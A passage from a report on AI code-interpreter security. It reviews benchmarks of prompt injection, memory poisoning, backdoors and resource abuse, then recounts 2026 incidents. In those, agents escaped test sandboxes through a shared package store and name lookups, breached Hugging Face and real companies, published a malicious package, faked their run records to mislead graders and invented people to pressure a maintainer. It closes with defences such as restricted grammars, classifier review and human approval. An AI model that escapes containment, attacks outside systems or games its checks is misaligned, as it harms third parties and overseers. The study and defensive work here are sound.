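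Later in 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reported much lower rates on the same 500 prompts, 1% for Llama 3 405B and 0.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, a difference of about one answer. The Llama rate fell to zero when the team added Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests and answers. However, Meta had trained Llama Guard 3 on examples of interpreter abuse, and the prompts are openly malicious, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who words the request more carefully. The team expected real attackers to find a way around both models and recommended a sandbox as the first priority.

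In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) did run the code, placing each agent in a Docker container with files, websites and running processes they had prepared. After the agent finished, a script could check the container to see, for example, whether a system file still existed. They wrote 30 Python cases for each of 25 scenarios, translated the cases for 20 of the scenarios into Bash (a command-line language), and expressed every case as code, as a short summary and as a detailed description, for a total of 4,050 prompts.

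The 19 agents tested refused most often when a request would damage the operating system or its files. They were much less careful with code that had a security bug, such as weak encryption. They also refused requests in plain language less often than requests that contained the code itself.

However, the scoring has a flaw that makes the agents look safer than they were. The script in Guo and colleagues' published procedure searches for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I apologize" before it checks for harm. If an agent deletes a file and then apologises, the script records a refusal and doesn't check the file. It would do the same if an agent apologised for a typing error and then ran the corrected attack.

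Other features of the test make the agents look more dangerous. In some scenarios, the attack is just a request to run a buggy program, such as one that doesn't handle an unexpected value. Running it in a test container harms nobody, and the bug matters only if somebody later puts the code into a real system. Guo and colleagues still count a successful run as a successful attack.

### Heavy calculations on commercial services

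*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested the interpreters that OpenAI and Google host for their customers. Chua, who works at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, focused on programs that use up processor time, memory or disk space. The benchmark has 1,260 prompts. Sixty are direct and simply ask for a heavy task. The other 1,200 combine 60 indirect prompts with 20 introductions each, which supply an innocent reason for the task, such as tuning a company's test servers.

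GPT-4.1, also one of the seven models tested, sorted the outcomes into six categories. The "other" column below combines three of them: suggesting a safer task, asking a question, and writing code that didn't do what was requested.

| Model | Refused | Completed | Timed out | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 22.6% |
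| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

The o4-mini model refused most often and also completed the most tasks, which Chua calls paradoxical. This happened because all the models refused so rarely that refusals hardly affected the other outcomes, and o4-mini seldom asked questions or wrote code that didn't work.

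A completed task may not have done any harm. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, such as 1–2 GB of memory, to avoid causing real damage. A completed task is therefore a heavy calculation that the service allows and that some customers pay to run. The judge received only the reply, the code and its output, which would not show whether the provider's machines had slowed down for anyone else.

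Timeouts are ambiguous too. Google stopped programs after 30 seconds, while one of the published prompts asks for a calculation that lasts at least 90. A timeout on that prompt shows Google's limit working. The high timeout rates for the Gemini models may say more about this limit than about the models. (Chua's own limit is five minutes in one part of the paper and three in another.)

Chua also concludes that indirect prompts consistently get past the models' defences, but the results are mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 25.0% of the direct tasks and 16.0% of the indirect ones, although it timed out more often on the indirect ones (29.3% against 6.7%). By contrast, o4-mini completed 60.0% of the direct tasks and 70.7% of the indirect ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so the innocent introductions may not have caused either difference.

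### Words or code

Ba and colleagues reused RedCode's 25 scenarios and delivered the harmful request in four ways:

- direct prompt injection;
- indirect prompt injection, through the results of a tool;
- memory poisoning, in which the attacker adds a false conversation history where the assistant ran harmful code and the user praised it;
- a prompt-based backdoor, in which the attacker adds a rule to the developer's instructions that takes effect when a certain word appears.

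Ba and colleagues tested two open-source agents. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to a computer's command line, and they ran it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. OpenCodeInterpreter scans the code for forbidden commands and then runs it in a sandbox. They tested OpenCodeInterpreter with three small models that its developers had trained for it. They worded each request in three ways, for a total of 54,000 tests.

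Their scoring corrects the flaw in RedCode's. A script checks the container first and gives 3 points if the harmful change happened, whatever the agent said. An agent that went along with the request but changed nothing gets 1 point, and anything else gets 0. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attack worked.

This rule doesn't quite fit theft. Reading a secret file changes nothing in the container, so a program that printed the file would get only 1 point under the published formula. Yet Ba and colleagues list reading sensitive files among the scenarios where the agents did worst, so they presumably counted the printed contents too.

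These are the average success rates for the six models:

| Attack | Plain instruction | Description of the code | Code itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 59.0% | 75.5% | 54.1% |
| Indirect injection | 71.7% | 75.9% | 64.2% |
| Memory poisoning | 74.4% | 75.4% | 61.0% |
| Backdoor | 17.4% | 23.3% | 14.4% |
| Average | 55.6% | 62.5% | 48.4% |

A plain instruction states the goal, such as listing the files in a folder. A description also explains, step by step, how to write the program. Ba and colleagues call the higher rate for descriptions "natural language disguise", because the request contains no dangerous code for a filter to detect.

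Descriptions may disguise an attack better than code does. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 33–40% of direct attacks written as code, but only 14–16% of those written as descriptions. Disguise can't explain why descriptions succeeded more often than plain instructions, by 7 percentage points, since neither contains code. It is more likely that a description helps the model write a program that works. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 and suggested that explanation.

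The comparison with code has another problem, because in the direct attacks Ba and colleagues presented instructions as strict orders but code as something to debug together. A model asked to help debug may well change the code, and the changed version may be harmless. The researchers noticed that GPT-5-mini seemed to rewrite harmful code rather than refuse it, and took this as a trait of the model, but it could just as easily be an effect of the prompt.

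Ba and colleagues also argue that more capable models can be easier to attack because they follow instructions better. They cite direct attacks, which succeeded 70.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 67.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 750 tests per model, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three, had the lowest average attack success rate on OpenInterpreter, 48.0% for plain instructions.

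### When the test supplies the code

Ba and colleagues carried out indirect injection differently on the two agents. On OpenInterpreter, they put the harmful material into a tool's output, so the model still had to read it and write the program. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the test software replaced the code the model had just written with the harmful code, so the model had no opportunity to refuse.

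The choice of model seems to have made almost no difference to the results. Success rates on OpenCodeInterpreter were between 75.7% and 79.1% for all three models and all three wordings, and one model scored exactly 75.7% three times. The tables also give refusal rates of about 15% for these tests, although the models had nothing to refuse. Those refusals must come from the agent's filter, from permission errors or from the way the script read the output.

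OpenCodeInterpreter's filter and sandbox let through more than three-quarters of the harmful code they are supposed to stop. That result is useful, but it doesn't measure prompt injection, in which the attacker has to get the model to cooperate.

Without these nine results, the averages become 60.4% for descriptions, 52.5% for plain instructions and 44.4% for code. The order is the same and the gaps are slightly wider, so the substitution doesn't explain the effect of wording. It does undermine Ba and colleagues' finding that OpenCodeInterpreter was the more vulnerable of the two agents to indirect injection, because the two faced different attacks.

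A fairer comparison comes from another 3,000 tests, in which Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenCodeInterpreter as well:

| Attack, with GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenInterpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Indirect injection | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Memory poisoning | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Backdoor | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 60.0% |

OpenCodeInterpreter was much better against memory poisoning but worse against backdoors. Ba and colleagues conclude that a secure design provides a "safety floor", but the average improvement was only 3 points.

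The backdoor results also show that a weak model can look safe. Backdoors succeeded at most 2.4% of the time with OpenCodeInterpreter's own small models. When Ba and colleagues used plain instructions, those models followed the hidden rule in at most 7.6% of tests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo followed it in 65.9% on the same agent. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that the small models were too limited to carry out the attacker's instructions.

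### Separating safety from incompetence

One solution is to score an agent only on the tasks it can complete. Suppose a weak agent can complete 40 of 100 tasks and causes harm in 20 of those 40, while a strong agent can complete 90 and causes harm in 27 of those 90. Across all 100 tasks, the weak agent's rate of harm is lower, 20% against 27%. If we count only the tasks each agent can complete, the weak agent's rate is higher, 50% against 30%.

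Feng and colleagues' benchmark of October 2026 has 212 programming tasks, each containing a trap such as an unsafe package or a misleading instruction in a file. Each task is paired with a similar one without the trap, and an agent's result on the risky task counts only if the agent can complete the other. Scripts, rather than a language model, check files, databases and server logs for harm.

The team tested 11 models in five coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. Agents with similar scores on the twins often had very different safety results. Agents sometimes caused harm even after explicitly recognising the risk, so a sensible warning in a reply is no better evidence of safety than a refusal.

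The 20.9% figure shows that a strong model of 2026 can still fail this kind of test fairly often, but it doesn't describe everyday use. Feng and colleagues adjusted their tasks to try to make a small model fall into the trap but complete the twin. In some tasks, the user also asks outright for the forbidden action.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the surrounding software more directly by running one model, GLM-5.2, in six coding products and changing the security settings. Turning on automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking for confirmation, raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work, so part of the earlier safety probably came from agents stopping before they finished. In separate tests, network isolation cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also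 reduced the share of legitimate work completed by 24.5 percentage points.

These changes occurred with the model held constant, yet they are larger than most of the differences between models in the other tests. A success rate therefore describes one combination of model, product and settings, and a customer who changes any of these can't assume that the rate still applies.

### Which results apply to hosted interpreters

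Only Chua tested commercial hosted interpreters, and the models are from 2025. They refused so few heavy calculations that a provider has to rely on fixed resource limits, however old the model is. A customer can test those limits without knowing anything about the model.

The success rates from RedCode and CIBER can't be used as risk estimates for a provider's hosted interpreter, because the same program does less damage in a temporary container than on a laptop. The substitution attack doesn't apply there, because an outsider would have to control the provider's software between the model and the interpreter, and anyone with that much access could run code without involving the model.

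Memory poisoning and backdoors carry over in some cases. An ordinary ChatGPT user's conversation history is stored on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders can't normally edit it. But many developers store their customers' conversations themselves and send them to the model with each request, so an attacker who can change those records can add a false history. A backdoor requires control of the developer's instructions. Anyone who uses a stranger's custom GPT gives the stranger that control, as in Check Point's demonstration with the false doctor.

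The effect of wording is the most likely to carry over, since Ba and colleagues found that attacks described in words were more successful than attacks written as code with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini as well as with the small models. However, direct attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked best with code. A hosted service that screens only the user's message for dangerous code would miss many attacks, so it should also screen the program the model writes.

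The setup in the two benchmarks from October 2026 is closer to that of a coding agent on a developer's own computer. Many of the traps need a network connection or a package installation, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted interpreters don't allow by default. The results are more relevant if a customer turns on network access or connects the interpreter to other tools.

Checking for harm is also harder on a hosted service. A customer can plant a fake password in a container and watch for it on their own server, as Feng and colleagues did, and can list the container's files before and after each run. But the customer can't inspect the provider's host machine, so they can't tell whether an attack has reached another customer's data. Only the provider, or an auditor with the provider's permission, can check this.

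## Agents that acted outside their task in 2026

Benchmarks such as RedCode and CIBER give the agent a harmful request. In 2026, however, agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got around their restrictions or attacked real systems without any outsider telling them to, while working on tasks these organisations had set.

| Who ran the agents | Task | Intended network access | What happened |
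|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Completing a spreadsheet | Software packages only | An agent attacked the package store and failed |
| OpenAI, July | Attacking test software | Software packages only | Agents got out through the package store and broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, from April | Breaking into a simulated network | None | A misconfiguration left the internet open, and Claude broke into three organisations |
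| AISI, July | Breaking into a simulated network | Open internet | Agents targeted real people and projects |
| OpenAI, September | Answering a question about a blogger | A stored copy of the web | An agent reached a live chatbot through name lookups |

Most of the evidence comes from the organisations' own investigations, though OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the July attack.

### Warnings before the July attack

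OpenAI trains and tests agents in containers, one per run. The agents could typically use a command line, run Python and install packages. OpenAI kept packages in an internal store running JFrog's Artifactory to avoid connecting the containers to public registries such as PyPI. Many containers shared a login to this store.

On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files in Google Drive that the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get to the internet by attacking the package store, but the attack failed.

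Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board. The isolation between containers hadn't failed, but the runs could still communicate because they could all write to the same store.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board again, this time during a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop, although agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before.

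The agents' activity disabled the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios's description seems fairer, because OpenAI staff had noticed the message board twice, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or didn't see why it mattered.

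### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known security flaw into a working attack on test software. The agent proves success by retrieving secret text called a flag. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, to measure everything the models could do. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. Most of the attack came from agents using an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

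On 8 July, agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt store. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a website for publishing AI models and datasets.

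Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests ever used the board. But METR looked at 533 agents that were already active there before the attack, and over 90% of them took part in it.

The agents used login keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online, together with flaws in the company's own systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the website and gained full control of at least one production server. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored material in a stranger's account on another service.

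Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after an alert about activity in its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had been involved. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

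OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and required every run there to use a small virtual machine, at first with no outbound network access. It is also adding a second, independent layer of network controls for risky code, so that a single flaw is less likely to let the code escape. Software now checks the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying result.

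OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different attack.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked.

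According to METR, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could have submitted the right flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check, in which a model would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how this check worked.

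The agents attacked a company to find out about a second check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. The agents did download private benchmark files, but these could have served either purpose.

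The investigation has limits. METR had about 1,300 run records, including the agents' unedited reasoning. These were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says any important redactions are marked.

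Both reports give the impossible tasks as a partial cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also had more chance to find the board.

Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs. In at least 96 of METR's records, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while a different one actually ran. The cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's finding and OpenAI's statement could both be true if OpenAI means that nobody changed a log after the software wrote it, because an unchanged log can still contain false output.

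This is a problem for anyone who relies on such a record to check an agent's work. For example, the "Used Wolfram" box in the 2023 plug-in would be much less useful if the model could interfere with the software that filled it in.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs.

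Each task was to find a flag on a simulated network built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. So unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.

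In another run, Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's employees to install a package that didn't exist, and it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. This is much like slopsquatting, except that the model was the attacker and the test's designers had invented the name. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.

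In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is a reasonable argument, because the prompt was false and these tests normally use realistic targets. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

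The research model's decision to stop is encouraging, but each model faced a different task, and Anthropic warns against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison.

The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic says these would have blocked the attacks. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It plans to expand its continuous monitoring of test records and check its suppliers more rigorously. When it published its report, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

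### 122 runs with the internet open

AISI, which tests advanced models for the UK government, deliberately gave its agents internet access. The agents needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. It ran the agents in virtual machines, separated from the rest of its systems, and no agent tried to break out.

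AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside their task on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

These runs weren't independent, so the shares don't reliably show how often each model would do this. A Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and an agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another lab's agent had left in public.

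In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

A mistake in some of the prompts had led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. Also, nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with the internet connection.

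AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

### A search task in September

OpenAI's next publicly reported failure came on 20 September, when an agent in training had to find information about a person who had written a blog post, a task unrelated to cybersecurity. The agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

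When its searches failed, the agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. It then tested its network access. A direct request to a public chatbot failed, but name lookups still reached the internet, as they had in the interpreters of ChatGPT and AWS. The agent used these lookups to question the chatbot. After a successful test, it sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from the task. The clues came from a public post, so the leak itself probably did little harm.

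An alert reached a human reviewer. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It limited name lookups to an approved list and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the leak.

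OpenAI also abandoned training this model. The reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour, but a penalty can't undo what an agent has already done on a live network.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It had first used teams of agents to test its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI says it has since fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or that monitors would notice too late.

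The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

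### What applies to ordinary calculations

These cases can't be used to estimate the risk of asking a chatbot to add up a column of numbers. Anthropic found break-ins in 0.004% of the runs it reviewed. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8%, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high, but the two organisations used different tasks and counted different things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This count can't be converted to a rate because the total number of runs is unknown.

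Most of the serious harm came from tests that told a model to attack something, with some safeguards turned off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from one of its products, and found that the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI's report names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. A large effect is still believable, because Zhu and colleagues also found big differences when they changed an agent's settings but not its model.

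The spreadsheet and search tasks are closer to what people ask of a code interpreter. Another training task is also closer to this kind of use: an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time there. It received a reward for this, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

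All three cases happened in training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so customers may see this behaviour much less often. But customers do set tasks that turn out to be impossible. If Joe's spreadsheet linked to a bank statement that the interpreter couldn't open, the model should tell him that. None of these reports measures how often a model in a commercial interpreter would try to get around the restriction instead.

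If it did try, the network restrictions would have to stop it, even though Joe meant no harm. A provider can test these restrictions from inside a container before running any model there. Anthropic and Irregular could have found their open connection this way.

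## Checking and restricting code before it runs

A host application can also reject a program before it reaches the sandbox, most reliably by having the model write in a language that has no commands for harmful operations.

### A calculator's grammar

A grammar is a set of rules for which texts count as valid. A simple one for arithmetic has three rules:

- an expression is one or more terms, joined by + or -;
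- a term is one or more factors, joined by * or /;
- a factor is a number, or an expression in parentheses.

By these rules, `2*(3+4)` is a single term with the factors 2 and `(3+4)`, and the part in parentheses is an expression with the terms 3 and 4. A parser records this structure as a tree:

```
    *
   / \
  2   +
     / \
    3   4
```

The calculator works upwards from the bottom. It adds 3 and 4 to get 7, then multiplies by 2 to get 14.

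Python's built-in `ast` module can turn text into such a tree without running it. The developer then writes a short evaluator:

```python
import ast, operator
from fractions import Fraction

ALLOWED = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
           ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def value(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) is int:
        return Fraction(node.value)
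    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in ALLOWED:
        return ALLOWED[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
    raise ValueError("not allowed")

def calculate(text):
    if len(text) > 200:
        raise ValueError("too long")
    return value(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)
```

If the model writes `open("notes.txt")`, `ast` also builds a tree for that, but the top of the tree is a function call. The evaluator has no rule for function calls, so it stops with an error without opening the file. Because the evaluator accepts only what is on its list, it rejects even dangerous code that nobody anticipated, whereas NumExpr's developers had to think of every danger in order to list what to reject.

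With only these four operators, the answer can't be much longer than the expression, so the 200-character limit also keeps the numbers small. If exponents are allowed, the seven-character expression `9**9**9` could tie up a server, so the calculator should estimate the size of each result before computing it. For positive whole numbers, aᵇ has about b·log₁₀(a) digits, so the calculator can reject any power that would exceed, say, 1,000 digits.

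### Reading a program without running it

This grammar has no loops, so it can't express the year-by-year solution to the bank problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a small special-purpose language with simple conditions and bounded loops, which have a fixed maximum number of rounds. Even a restricted version of Python is hard to analyse, partly because Python programs can inspect themselves. With bounded loops, every program eventually stops, but it can still run for a long time, since three nested loops of a million rounds each take 10¹⁸ steps.

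If the model has to use ordinary Python, the host application can run a static check, which examines a program without running it. The check can list the modules a program imports and find calls to `exec` and commands that save files. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

A static check of the program that overwrote Joe's spreadsheet with a summary would find the command that saves the file. But if the program builds the file name as it runs, the check may not reveal which file the command will write to. The host application then has to either reject a program that may be harmless or run it despite the risk.

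Better checkers leave fewer of these cases, but no checker can eliminate them. Suppose a function `deletes(p)` always returned the right answer to whether program p would ever delete a file. A programmer could then write this program, D:

```
if deletes(D):
    stop
else:
    delete a file
```

If `deletes(D)` is true, D stops without deleting anything, and if it is false, D deletes a file. The function is wrong either way, so no function can give the right answer for every program. (D needs access to its own text, but a program can be written to include a copy of itself.) Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 about whether a program ever stops, and Henry Rice later extended it to almost every question about what programs do.

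The proof shows that no checker can be right about every program, but a checker can still avoid approving any harmful program if it also rejects some harmless ones. The calculator's evaluator is an extreme example of such a checker.

Another option is to run the program and undo its changes if necessary. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems for coding agents with software that rolls back a blocked command and gives the agent the reason for the block. Rollback works for changes to files but not for sent emails.

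### Review by another model

A language model can judge things that a static check can't, such as whether an action fits the user's request. Claude Code has a setting called auto mode that uses a model for this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some of the agent's actions skip review, including reading files and editing files within the project. Most others first go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them.

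The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier toward approval. It also removes tool results because they usually are where injected instructions appear.

A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, and Anthropic tells it to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the classifier considers the same action again, this time with written reasoning. Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out:

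| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

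Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode had a miss rate of 81% in an outside test of 128 server-management scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so this isn't the rate for everyday work. But many of the risky changes were file edits that skipped the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't catch them.

The classifier's reliance on the user's messages can also be a weakness. When *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode with the instruction for an action in the user's input, auto mode allowed every action. That is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but if a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the classifier may treat the stranger's instructions as the user's.

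Even a much better classifier would be vulnerable to repeated attacks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A blocked attack repeated word for word will probably fail again, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than 63%. Limiting the attacker to three attempts lowers the probability to 3%. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, though an attacker who can reach thousands of users still gets many attempts.

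Besides the classifier, the model's own resistance to prompt injection is a defence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran without it, so almost all the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Automatic review made more difference to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the tested models might have succeeded more often.

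### Approval by a person

The traditional alternative is to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

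Developers might be more careful with their own files than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also benefits from a result that favours its product. But the gap is very large, and people blocked only six commands that auto mode had allowed. Using both checks on every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

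People can decide well only if the approval prompt contains the relevant information. Joe can't tell from a prompt to approve `python summary.py` that the program will overwrite his spreadsheet. The host application could instead show the question "Replace deposits.xlsx (9 columns) with a version that has 2 columns?" To do that, it has to first run the program on a copy of the spreadsheet and compare the result with the original. It should also write the question itself, because a model under an attacker's influence could describe the change as harmless.

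Approval prompts are most useful for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people, such as overwriting the only copy of a file, making a payment or sending data to a new recipient. Calculations on a copy in a sandbox don't need one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to an occasional, substantial question, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

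### Two models and an interpreter

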